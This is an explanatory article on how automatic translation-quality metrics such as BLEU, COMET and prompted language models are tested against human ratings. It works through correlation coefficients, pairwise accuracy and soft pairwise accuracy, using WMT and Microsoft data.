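# Testing automatic evaluation metrics against human judgements with pairwise accuracy and rank correlation

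## What does it take to evaluate an evaluator?

An automatic metric is a program that scores the quality of an AI system's output, such as a translation, a summary or an answer to a question. Developers use these scores in place of human ratings when they compare two versions of a system or publish a table of results. Meta-evaluation tests the metrics themselves by measuring how well their scores agree with human ratings of the same outputs. A statistic that measures this agreement is called a meta-metric.

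Much of the method comes from machine translation, particularly the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which ran its first evaluation campaign in 2006. Each year, WMT sets shared tasks, open competitions where research groups work on the same data. Some groups enter translation systems, and others enter metrics that score those systems' translations. The metrics task at WMT26 (2026) covered 21 language pairs and used human ratings as the standard.

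Developers use automatic metrics because human ratings, the standard against which metrics are tested, are expensive. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), six professional translators marked the errors in ten German versions of 1,418 English segments (a segment is one source text, here roughly a sentence). Three raters read each version, so each of the six worked through about 7,000 translated segments. A developer who changes a system every week cannot pay for that much rating each time, but a metric can score the same outputs for the price of some computing.

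But a metric can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gave participants an early ranking based on metrics alone, before the human ratings were ready. It warned that this ranking might favour systems that produce many candidate translations and use an automatic score to pick one. Such a system may do well on a related metric whether or not a reader would like the translation.

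### Kinds of metric

Many metrics compare the output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. For example, the reference for the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" might be "We don't speak Italian".

The oldest metrics still in wide use score a translation by its overlap with the reference. BLEU measures how many of the translation's words and short runs of words also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of translations that are too short. chrF compares runs of characters instead. These metrics can score a wrong translation above a correct one. For example, "We don't speak Spanish" is wrong but shares three of its four words with the reference, while the correct "Italian is not a language we speak" shares only three of seven.

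BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare words by meaning instead of requiring exact matches. A pretrained language model turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The metric then matches words in the translation with words in the reference by how close their embeddings are, so a translation with "talk" can get some credit when the reference has "speak". YiSi-1 also gives more weight to rarer words.

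Trained metrics learn from past human ratings. COMET-22 is a language model fine-tuned to predict a rating from the source, the translation and the reference. MetricX-25 applies the same method to a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, using WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. Some trained metrics use only the source and the translation.

The newest kind of metric needs no training on ratings. GEMBA, introduced by Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann in 2023, is a prompt for a general-purpose language model. In one version, printed in full in *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023), the model gives a score from 0 to 100, on a scale from "No meaning preserved" to "Perfect meaning and grammar". *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a recent descendant, which prompts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for a score without a list of errors or a justification.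 It needed 68.2 million input tokens to score the WMT26 test set. WMT26 also listed older kinds of metric as baselines, including BLEU, chrF, BERTScore, YiSi-1 and COMET-22, alongside several prompted language models.

### What the human raters do

The "human score" in a meta-evaluation has meant different things in different years. In 2006, WMT's raters judged adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency, each on a five-point scale. From 2008 to 2016, the official method was relative ranking, in which raters ordered several translations of the same source from best to worst. These rankings don't measure how good any one translation is. In direct assessment, which became the official method in 2017, raters score one translation at a time from 0 to 100.

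Freitag and colleagues objected that any such number rests on an unspoken tally of errors, and that raters should write the tally down. Their version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) does this. A professional translator highlights each error and gives it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. The score follows by arithmetic:

- a major error costs 5 points
- a minor error costs 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation
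- a translation too garbled for anyone to pick out single errors costs 25 points

Zero is a perfect score and 25 is the worst. The weight of 5 for major errors was chosen after testing weights from 1 to 10, because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell systems apart.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its task with a bad translation of the Italian sentence above: "I don't speak Spanish!" An MQM rater would probably mark "Spanish" as a major accuracy error, "I" (for "we") as another, and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error. The penalty is 5 + 5 + 0.1 = 10.1. A more lenient rater who marked "I" as a minor error would give 6.1, so the score still depends on the rater's judgement.

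Error Span Annotation (ESA), used for 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025, is a cheaper compromise. Raters mark each error span and its severity, but not its category, and then give a score on a slider from 0 to 100. WMT's 2025 guidance described 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect"; the Italian example scored 25. In 2026 WMT moved to contrastive ESA, which shows the rater three systems' translations side by side. In a trial on English–Japanese translations reported in *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), this cut the average time per segment from 77.8 seconds, when raters saw one translation at a time, to 53.7 seconds.

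The choice of rating method can change the human judgements that metrics are tested against. In the 2021 study, one of the human translations ranked last of ten under WMT's own ratings but third under MQM.

### Systems and segments

A test of a metric starts with a grid of outputs from N systems on the same M segments. People rate each output, and the metric scores it. N usually ranges from a handful to a few dozen, and M from some tens to a few thousand. Here is an invented grid with three systems and four segments. Each cell gives the human rating, then the metric's score, both out of 100.

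| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 / 80 | 70 / 82 | 95 / 78 | 85 / 88 | 85 / 82 |
| System B | 80 / 84 | 85 / 72 | 70 / 80 | 65 / 76 | 75 / 78 |
| System C | 60 / 70 | 75 / 78 | 80 / 72 | 45 / 68 | 65 / 72 |

Two items form a concordant pair if the metric and the humans rank them in the same order, and a discordant pair if the orders are opposite. System-level evaluation uses only the averages in the last column. Both the human and the metric averages rank A above B and B above C, so all three pairs are concordant and the metric looks perfect.

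Segment-level evaluation compares the three systems' individual outputs within each segment, which gives twelve pairs in total. All three pairs are concordant in segment 4, and all three are discordant in segment 2. Across all segments, six pairs are concordant and six are discordant, which is no better than chance.

These results are consistent because the metric's mistakes on single outputs happen to cancel when averaged, which is common when there are hundreds of segments instead of four. Whether the mistakes matter depends on how the metric is used. Someone choosing which system to buy only needs the averages to be right, but picking the best of several candidate translations, or finding the sentences that need a human editor, requires the single scores to be right.

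There is also far less evidence at the system level than at the segment level. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) analysed 2022 data with 13 to 15 systems per language pair, which gives at most 105 pairs of systems for each. The same data had about 120,000 pairs of outputs for the same segment in English–German alone.

### Three coefficients

Counting pairs is only one way to reduce two columns of scores to a single number. Suppose n items have human scores h₁ … hₙ, with average h̄, and metric scores m₁ … mₙ, with average m̄.

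Pearson's r measures how closely the points (hᵢ, mᵢ) lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² )

Spearman's ρ (rho) is Pearson's r applied to ranks instead of scores. If no two items tie, and dᵢ is the difference between item i's rank in the human list and its rank in the metric's list, the formula reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ (tau) uses only the number of concordant pairs C and discordant pairs D. Without ties it is

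τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tied pairs count as neither concordant nor discordant, and variants of τ differ in how they treat ties. All three coefficients range from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (complete agreement), and 0 means no relation of the kind the coefficient measures.

These measures can disagree about which of two metrics is better. Deutsch and colleagues show this with invented scores. In a smaller example, five systems have human scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first metric gets the scale about right but swaps two pairs of neighbouring systems. The second gets the order exactly right but gives the best system a score that is far too high.

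| Metric's scores | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By Pearson's r the first metric wins, by the other two the second does.

The disagreement comes from what each formula leaves out. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ ignore the size of the differences, so replacing the 100 with a 6 would not change either of them. Putting two systems in the wrong order lowers τ by the same amount whether raters could barely tell them apart or scored them very differently. ρ penalizes an item that lands many ranks from its proper place more heavily, because it squares the rank differences. Pearson's r takes size into account, but it assumes that equal steps in human score go with equal steps in metric score, and a single extreme item can dominate it. In Deutsch and colleagues' example, adding one far-off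 point to a noisy metric produced an r of 0.99, while τ was 0.82.

A metric that rated every output 20 points too high would still do just as well on all three measures. The error is harmless for ranking systems, but it is a serious problem for a company that publishes every translation scoring above 85.

### Why there is no single right definition of agreement

A meta-evaluation thus requires choosing at least a coefficient and a way of grouping the scores. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined the three coefficients with four groupings and applied the resulting twelve measures to 32 metrics, on data from translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks. On the summarisation data, no two measures ranked the metrics identically. Changing the grouping usually altered the ranking more than changing the coefficient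 did.

The effect is also large in real competitions. The table below gives the ranks of some metrics at WMT25, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references. Lavie and colleagues let metrics share a rank when the difference between them was not statistically significant. At both levels, they used statistics based on pairwise comparisons. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are general-purpose language models that the organisers simply prompted for scores.

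| Metric | Kind | System-level rank | Segment-level rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted language model | 1 | 18 |
| Claude 4 | prompted language model | 2 | 31 |
| GEMBA-v2 | prompted language model | 3 | 9 |
| YiSi-1 | embedding similarity | 4 | 1 |
| chrF | character overlap | 4 | 2 |
| BLEU | word overlap | 6 | 6 |
| COMET-22 | trained | 9 | 8 |
| MetricX-25 | trained | 9 | 10 |

Which metric was best in 2025 depends on what it was being judged on. BLEU ranked surprisingly high, above two trained metrics at both levels, although Fernandes and colleagues had written two years earlier that it kept little correlation with human judgement as systems improved. The organisers could not fully explain this, but they suggested harder source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages as possible causes. The ranking may have changed since. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family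 of translation models, lists among its references the findings of the 2026 round, which are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

Some uses of a metric require a different kind of agreement with human judgements. WMT26 added a task in which the metric only has to classify each segment as error-free or not, so that a publisher knows which segments can go out without a human check. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between two sets of yes-or-no labels. A metric could rank systems perfectly and still do badly on this task if its threshold for labelling a segment error-free is poorly chosen.

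Gao and colleagues tested the consistency of meta-metrics by splitting each dataset in half at random, ranking the metrics on both halves, and checking how well the two rankings agreed. Pearson's r over all outputs pooled together did best, with an average agreement of 0.77, against 0.49 for Kendall's τ at the system level. It was also the best at telling metrics apart. Both properties are useful, but a consistent meta-metric can still rank metrics wrongly. If pooling all outputs gives some metric an undeserved advantage, it will probably do so in both halves of the data, and the two rankings will share the same error.

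## How does pairwise accuracy score a metric that ranks systems?

People who run a metric on whole systems mostly want to choose between two of them, such as a new model and last month's, or their own system and a competitor's. Pairwise accuracy (PA) scores a metric on that choice. It is the share of system pairs in which the system with the higher average metric score also has the higher average human rating.

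With N systems there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them are concordant, then

PA = C / (N(N − 1)/2)

A metric that always agrees with the raters gets 1, a metric that always disagrees gets 0, and tossing a coin for each pair gives 0.5 on average.

This is Kendall's τ on a different scale. Write P for the number of pairs. Without ties, every pair that is not concordant is discordant, so D = P − C and

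τ = (C − D) / (C + D) = (C − (P − C)) / P = 2C/P − 1 = 2 PA − 1

A PA of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a τ of 0.5, and the two measures always rank metrics in the same order. Ignoring ties has little effect here, because averages over hundreds of segments are almost never exactly equal. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) give this derivation in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* and note that the paper usually credited with PA does not mention Kendall, whose coefficient dates from 1938.

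Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues argued in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) that the most important quality of a metric is that it reliably identifies the better of two systems. Pairwise accuracy (PA) is easy to interpret for this purpose. A PA of 0.75 means that for three out of four pairs, the metric picks the system that the raters scored higher.

They also ignored the size of the differences because they wanted to pool results from many languages. Some metrics, especially BLEURT, used different ranges of scores for translations into English and out of it, so the same gap in score could be large in one language pair and small in another. Which system scored higher means the same thing in every language, so those results can be counted together.

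### How one bad system distorts Pearson's r

WMT ranked metrics by Spearman's ρ from 2007 to 2013 and by Pearson's r from 2014 to 2020. The organisers changed to r because ρ ignores the size of the differences between scores, so swapping two neighbouring systems lowers ρ equally whether their scores are close or far apart. But r also has a problem, which an example with four systems illustrates.

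| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.83 |
| B | 89 | 0.84 |
| C | 88 | 0.85 |
| D | 60 | 0.50 |

Pearson's r is almost perfect, at about 0.995, even though the metric puts the three good systems in exactly the wrong order. Pearson's r depends on distances from the average, and D lowers both averages so much that A, B and C all lie well above them. The order of those three therefore hardly affects r. Giving them the right order (0.85, 0.84, 0.83) would only raise it to just under 1.

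PA is much less favourable. The metric orders the three pairs that include D correctly and the other three incorrectly, so PA is 0.5 and τ is 0. Without D, Pearson's r is −1 and PA is 0.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found the same effect in the results of WMT's 2019 metrics task. Twenty-two systems had translated from English into German, and two were far worse than the rest. Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 at random, and every metric they examined had an r above 0.97 whenever the draw included the worst system.

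They proposed removing such outliers before computing r, with a rule that uses medians:

1. Find the median of the systems' human scores.
2. Take each system's distance from that median, find the median of these distances, and multiply it by 1.483. This gives the median absolute deviation (MAD).
3. Divide each system's distance by the MAD, and drop the system if the result is above 2.5.

In the example, the median is 88.5 and the distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 28.5. Their median is 1, so the MAD is 1.483. System A is about 1 MAD from the median and D is about 19, so the rule removes D. The more familiar rule, which counts standard deviations from the mean, would have kept D, because a single extreme score shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. By that measure, D is only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

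The rule uses only the human scores. Removing a system that the raters liked but the metric scored very low would hide evidence of a mistake by the metric, even though the system may also look like an outlier on a plot.

The table gives Pearson's r before and after the removal for some of the 2019 language pairs. YiSi-2 is a reference-free version of YiSi-1 that compares the translation with the source.

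| Language pair | Systems removed | BLEU | YiSi-1 | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 of 22 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 2 of 11 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| Chinese–English | 2 of 15 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.62 |
| English–Russian | 1 of 12 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.98 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | 1 of 11 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.92 → 1.00 | −0.57 → 0.82 |

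For English–German, BLEU seemed almost as good as YiSi-1 until the two bad systems were removed. YiSi-2 is a more extreme case. Its 0.92 came entirely from scoring the worst systems low, and its scores for the other twenty had no relation to the human ratings.

Removing a system can also make a metric look better than it is. Most metrics scored the worst Gujarati–English system too high, and dropping that system hides the error. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues did not want the trimmed correlation to be reported alone.

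Trimming doesn't make r stable in small samples either. The 2019 organisers had noticed that for some language pairs the correlations fell towards or below zero when they kept only the four best systems, which suggested that metrics fail on high-quality translation. Mathur and colleagues repeated the calculation for each group of four neighbouring systems in the quality ranking and found that the correlations varied wildly across the whole range. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. They concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few for this method to show whether metrics get worse as systems get better.

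A faulty metric score can distort a correlation as much as a bad system can. Kocmi and colleagues found that the scores submitted to the 2020 task for COMET, a trained metric, were wrong for one English–Chinese system. Leaving out English–Chinese raised COMET's average correlation over the language pairs from 0.853 to 0.908, the highest of the metrics they compared.

PA limits this kind of influence. However bad a system is, it appears in N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs, a share of 2/N. That is half of all pairs in the four-system example, but 9% with 22 systems.

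### Microsoft's test on 3,344 pairs

*To Ship or Not to Ship* used data from Microsoft, which had human raters check its translation systems before release. Between mid-2018 and early 2021, Microsoft collected 2.3 million ratings of single sentences from 4,380 systems in 232 translation directions. By comparison, WMT's metrics tasks covered about 170 systems a year. Paid bilingual raters scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the source, without seeing a reference. A typical campaign compared two to four systems on the same 500 or so sentences, and Kocmi and colleagues paired systems only within the same campaign.

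The comparison covers twelve metrics. Five work on the text itself, including BLEU, chrF and EED, a form of edit distance. The other seven use pretrained neural models, among them COMET-src, the reference-free version of COMET, and Prism-src, a reference-free metric built on a translation model.

Many pairs of systems had similar human ratings, and a metric can pick the higher-rated system in such a pair by luck. Kocmi and colleagues therefore also computed PA on only the pairs whose human ratings differed significantly under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test gives a p-value, roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two systems were equally good. The table shows PA in per cent for seven of the metrics.

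| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with p below 0.05 | 1,176 pairs with p below 0.001 | 541 pairs with p between 0.001 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 99.2 | 90.6 |
| COMET-src | 83.2 | 95.3 | 98.1 | 89.1 |
| BERTScore | 78.3 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 81.0 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 96.2 | 75.0 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 74.3 |
| Prism-src | 73.4 | 85.3 | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| EED | 68.8 | 79.4 | 84.6 | 68.2 |

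COMET had the highest accuracy. Most surprisingly, COMET-src did nearly as well without a reference. Counting only pairs with p below 0.05 raised every metric's accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points and left their order unchanged. No metric reached 100% even on the clearest pairs, so the metrics or the raters still made mistakes there.

The figures also imply that COMET agreed with the raters on about 70% of the 1,627 pairs that the restriction removed, and BLEU on about 60%. If the systems in each pair had been equal in quality, both rates should have been near 50%. Many of the pairs probably did differ in quality, but by too little for 500 sentences to establish.

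Kocmi and colleagues used the last column of the table to check for outliers, since it leaves out both the near-ties and the pairs that are easy to tell apart. They reported that the order of the metrics did not change. The top six do keep their order, but Prism-src rises from eleventh to seventh, above chrF and BLEU.

COMET might have had an unfair advantage, because its developers trained it on WMT's human ratings of translated news. Kocmi and colleagues removed all WMT test sets from their data and also looked at news translated into languages that WMT's raters had never covered. On those system pairs, COMET scored 97.3% and BLEU 89.9%. On 78 pairs from European parliamentary debates, the gap was much wider, at 93.6% against 61.5%. The study provides less evidence about translation that doesn't involve English, which made up only 90 of the pairs, or about languages with little training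 data.

The 2021 comparison recommended COMET as the main metric, with chrF in support, and advised dropping BLEU. The ranking behind that advice is now dated, as it did not include any metrics based on large language models. At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues found that such metrics performed strongly at the system level.

### Easy pairs raise every metric's score

Any reasonable metric can tell a good system from a terrible one. Suppose a share w of the pairs is so easy that every metric gets them right. Then

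PA = w + (1 − w) × (PA on the hard pairs)

If two metrics get 90% and 70% of the hard pairs right, and both get every easy pair right, the gap in their pairwise accuracy depends on how many pairs are easy. With no easy pairs, they are 20 points apart. If 80% of the pairs are easy, they score 98% and 94%, so both look excellent and the gap is only 4 points.

This happens in Microsoft's data. COMET was 16.3 points ahead of BLEU on the 541 harder pairs and 4.6 points ahead on the 1,176 easiest. Over both groups combined, its lead was 8.3 points, the figure in the column for p below 0.05.

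Adding more bad systems to the four-system example raises PA further. If raters score a fifth system, E, at 50 and the metric places it correctly, PA rises from 0.5 to 0.7. A sixth system, F, scored at 40 and also placed correctly, raises PA to 0.8, even though the metric still ranks A, B and C in reverse order. PA therefore keeps a weaker form of the outlier problem, because several bad systems can make a poor metric look respectable, although one cannot dominate the result.

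A pairwise accuracy (PA) of 0.8 means little unless we know how far apart the systems were in quality. We can compare two metrics' PA on the same pairs of systems, but not one metric's PA on two different sets of systems. A rise in PA from one year to the next may only mean that the systems were further apart.

The way developers select systems can also favour a particular metric. Microsoft had used BLEU during development to decide which new models to send to human raters, so a better model with a lower BLEU score usually never reached them. Kocmi and colleagues looked at campaigns that compared two of Microsoft's own models and one from another company. On 161 pairs of successive Microsoft models, BLEU had the highest accuracy of all twelve metrics, at 99.4%, with COMET at 98.1%. On 246 pairs of a Microsoft model and the outside system, BLEU's accuracy fell to 90.7%, while COMET's was 98.4%.

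Kocmi and colleagues took this as indirect evidence that BLEU had led Microsoft to reject better models. They also allowed that pairs preselected by BLEU might be easy for any metric, and most of the twelve metrics scored above 95% on them. Only human ratings of the rejected models could show which explanation is right. Either way, BLEU's 99.4% is not a fair estimate of how often it would be right about a new model, because preselection had already removed the pairs where it was most likely to be wrong.

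### What PA leaves out

PA gives the same weight to every pair. A second metric could order systems A, B and C correctly but put D on top. It would be wrong about the three pairs that include D and right about the other three, so its PA would be 0.5, the same as the first metric's. But the first metric would be more useful to a buyer choosing the top-ranked system, because its choice, C, is 2 points worse than the best system, while the second metric's choice, D, is 30 points worse.

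Pearson's r would easily separate these two metrics because it uses the size of the differences, which is also why it overrated the first one. According to Thompson and colleagues, WMT stopped using Spearman's ρ because it ignores the size of the differences, and the move to PA in 2021 brought that problem back. There may therefore be no coefficient that avoids both problems.

A metric is also more often right when its scores clearly separate two systems. When Kocmi and colleagues kept only the pairs whose metric scores differed significantly in a statistical test, COMET's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 95.1% and BLEU's from 74.6% to 83.4%. PA counts narrow and wide leads the same, although someone using the metric would want to know which it was.

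PA is also coarse. It is the number of correct pairs divided by a fixed total, so with N systems it can take only N(N − 1)/2 + 1 different values, or seven for four systems. The English–German data from WMT's 2022 task had 14 systems, which makes 91 pairs and 92 possible values, but metrics that do better than chance use only the upper half. Thompson and colleagues computed PA for 21 metrics on these data. The scores ranged from 0.626 to 0.813, or from 57 to 74 correct pairs. That range contains only 18 possible values, so some metrics had to tie. The 21 metrics had only 11 different scores, and five metrics had the same one.

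The pairs are also not independent evidence. A metric that ranks 14 systems correctly, except that it puts the best one last, misplaces only one system but gets 13 of the 91 pairs wrong.

WMT ran into these limits soon after adopting the measure. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021) made PA the official statistic in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, on the grounds that people mainly use metrics to rank systems. They pooled three language pairs to get a single score. On news text, these had 13, 13 and 14 translation systems, which gave 247 system pairs in all. The top metric, tgt-regEMT, ranked 191 of them correctly, and BLEU ranked 183 correctly. The significance test could not separate the eight metrics in the top group.

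A year later, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, still praised pairwise accuracy (PA) for being easy to interpret and close to how people use metrics. But they complained that three language pairs give too few comparisons to tell metrics apart, and they cut PA to a quarter of the final score and based the rest on 200 other measurements. In 2024, WMT replaced PA at the system level with soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confident the metric and the raters are about each pair.

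## How does soft pairwise accuracy use statistical confidence?

Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, can give a metric partial credit for a pair of systems, whereas pairwise accuracy (PA) gives full credit or none. Careful developers comparing two systems look at which one scores higher and also test whether the difference is statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to which segments happened to be in the test set. Thompson and colleagues therefore concluded that a good metric should reproduce both the raters' ordering of each pair and their confidence in it.

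SPA measures confidence with two p-values for each pair of systems, one computed from the human ratings and one from the metric's scores.

### The paired permutation test

Both p-values come from the same test. For systems A and B, it works as follows:

1. Average each system's scores over all segments, and subtract B's average from A's.
2. For each segment, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two systems' scores for that segment. On tails, leave them alone.
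3. Compute the difference between the two averages again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is at least as large as the original one.

If A and B were equally good, it wouldn't matter which score carried which label, so the shuffled differences show what chance alone can produce. The test is called paired because it swaps scores only within a segment. Each side keeps one translation of every source text, so a very hard segment can't count twice against the same system.

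The p-values for systems A and B in the first section's invented grid of three systems and four segments can be worked out by hand. The raters gave system A 90, 70, 95 and 85, and system B 80, 85, 70 and 65. The differences are 10, −15, 25 and 20, which average 10. With four segments, there are 16 ways to choose which segments have the two systems' scores swapped. Three of these give an average difference of 10 or more: swapping nothing (10), swapping segment 2 (17.5), and swapping segments 1 and 2 (12.5). The human p-value is therefore 3/16, or about 0.19. The metric's differences are −4, 10, −2 and 12, which average 4. Four of the 16 combinations give an average of 4 or more, so the metric's p-value is 0.25.

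Hundreds of segments give far too many combinations to list, so Thompson and colleagues drew 1,000 at random. SPA can therefore vary slightly from one run to the next.

The p-value is one-sided, so it also shows which system the scores favour. A value near 0 means the scores clearly favour A, a value near 1 means they clearly favour B, and 0.5 means they favour neither. Swapping A and B turns each p into 1 − p (apart from exact ties), which leaves the gap between the human and metric p-values unchanged.

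The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two systems were equally good, swapping their scores would make no systematic difference to the data. It doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve or any other particular shape, which is useful because the distribution of scores varies widely between metrics.

### From p-values to a score

SPA is the average, over all pairs of systems, of one minus the gap between the two p-values:

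SPA = (2 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Systems A and B in the grid contribute 1 − |0.19 − 0.25| = 0.94.

Pairwise accuracy (PA) uses the same formula as soft pairwise accuracy, but with every p-value rounded to 0 or 1 (0.5 rounds up). If the raters and the metric prefer the same system, both p-values round to the same number and the pair contributes 1. If they prefer different systems, one rounds to 0 and the other to 1, and the pair contributes 0.

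The next example has three systems, X, Y and Z.

| Pair | Human p | Metric p | Credit under SPA | Credit under PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1 |
| X and Z | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Y and Z | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The metric and the raters rank Y and Z in opposite orders, but neither ranking clearly favours one over the other, so SPA deducts little. If the metric's last p-value were 0.99, indicating near certainty that Z is better, PA would still be 0.67. The credit for that pair under SPA would fall to 0.46, lowering SPA to 0.81.

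In a third case, the metric's last p-value is 0.01. The metric then agrees with the raters on all three winners, so its PA is 1, but its SPA is only 0.84. That is lower than the 0.94 of the metric that ranked Y and Z in the wrong order. Thompson and colleagues intended SPA to work this way. When the raters find two systems nearly equal, a metric gets full credit only if it also scores them as nearly equal.

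Thompson and colleagues show the p-values for the reference-based version of Prism on 12 English–German systems from WMT's 2023 task. For one pair, the human p-value was 0.53 and Prism's was 0.11. PA counts this as an error, while SPA gives it 0.58. For another pair, the human ratings favoured one system with near certainty and Prism's scores favoured the other with almost as much certainty, so SPA gave only 0.04. The human p-values were close to 0 or 1 for all but six of the 66 pairs, so most of the partial credit came from pairs where the human ratings were conclusive but Prism's scores were not.

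### Stability and separation

Thompson and colleagues tested whether SPA's results depend less than PA's on the particular systems and segments used, and whether SPA distinguishes between more metrics. They could not check directly whether SPA ranks metrics more correctly, because nobody knows the true ranking. Their data came from the 2022 and 2023 metrics tasks, with three language pairs from each year, 12 to 15 translation systems per pair, and expert MQM ratings. They left out reference-free metrics.

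In the first test, they drew random subsets of the systems, sometimes as few as six, and compared the metrics' scores with those from the full set. Averaged over 1,000 draws, SPA stayed closer to its full-set result than PA did to its own in all six datasets. They then kept the systems fixed and varied the number of segments, using two strong trained metrics, xCOMET and MetricX-23. SPA had narrower 95% confidence intervals than PA, and its intervals reached their final width with fewer segments.

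SPA is more stable than PA when two systems are nearly tied. Adding a few segments might move the human p-value for such a pair from 0.48 to 0.52. With 14 systems, and therefore 91 pairs, this shift reverses the human ranking of the pair and changes PA by 1/91, or 0.011. It changes SPA by at most 0.04/91, or 0.0004.

Thompson and colleagues describe PA as SPA with added noise from rounding. If so, removing the rounding should leave the metrics' scores much the same but make more of the differences between them statistically significant. The table shows their results, where a cluster is a group of metrics that share a rank because a test did not separate them.

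| Dataset | Metrics | Distinct PA values | Significant comparisons, PA → SPA | Clusters, PA → SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German | 21 | 11 | 108 → 163 | 5 → 8 |
| 2022 Chinese–English | 21 | 12 | 150 → 177 | 6 → 9 |
| 2022 English–Russian | 20 | 10 | 88 → 133 | 4 → 6 |
| 2023 English–German | 25 | 12 | 171 → 206 | 5 → 6 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 25 | 11 | 180 → 224 | 5 → 8 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 25 | 12 | 186 → 229 | 7 → 7 |

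SPA gave every metric a different value, except for two metrics that had identical scores in the 2023 English–German files, probably because of a data error. On average, SPA raised the number of significant comparisons by 31% and the number of clusters by 40%, though it added no clusters for the 2023 Chinese–English data.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found the same advantage on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, with reference-free metrics included. They used Kendall's τ, which ranks metrics as PA does when there are no ties. In the 2022 English–German data, τ separated 196 of the 465 pairs of metrics and SPA separated 306. Pearson's r separated 355, and it also beat SPA on the other five datasets. But WMT had stopped using r because a single bad system can dominate it, so separating more metrics can't be the only reason to prefer a meta-metric.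 The case for SPA is that it separates metrics better than PA without letting one bad system dominate, because once a difference is large enough, its p-value is practically 0 or 1 and making the system even worse has almost no effect.

### SPA at WMT

In 2025, the second year in which WMT ranked metrics by SPA, old metrics such as chrF and BLEU did surprisingly well. To find out whether the choice of SPA was part of the reason, Lavie and colleagues recomputed the system-level results with PA for 45 metrics and the 14 language pairs with references.

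| Metric | SPA | Rank by SPA | PA | Rank by PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 1 | 0.849 | 1 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 2 | 0.839 | 1 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 3 | 0.815 | 2 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 4 | 0.795 | 3 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 4 | 0.783 | 3 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 6 | 0.767 | 3 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 9 | 0.701 | 5 |

For 39 of the 45 metrics, the PA and SPA scores were within 0.01 of each other. The old metrics did just as well under PA, so SPA did not cause their surprisingly good results. The big difference was in the number of clusters, which was 20 under SPA and 10 under PA. The table shows the effect on BLEU, which shares third place with YiSi-1 and chrF under PA but falls two ranks behind them under SPA.

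Larger gaps between the two scores occurred mostly among weak metrics. AyaExpanse-8B, a small language model prompted for scores, got 0.576 under SPA and 0.550 under PA. This may be partly because SPA gives partial credit when a metric's comparison is inconclusive. A metric with a p-value of 0.5 for every pair would get at least 0.5 overall, and more if the human ratings were also inconclusive for some pairs.

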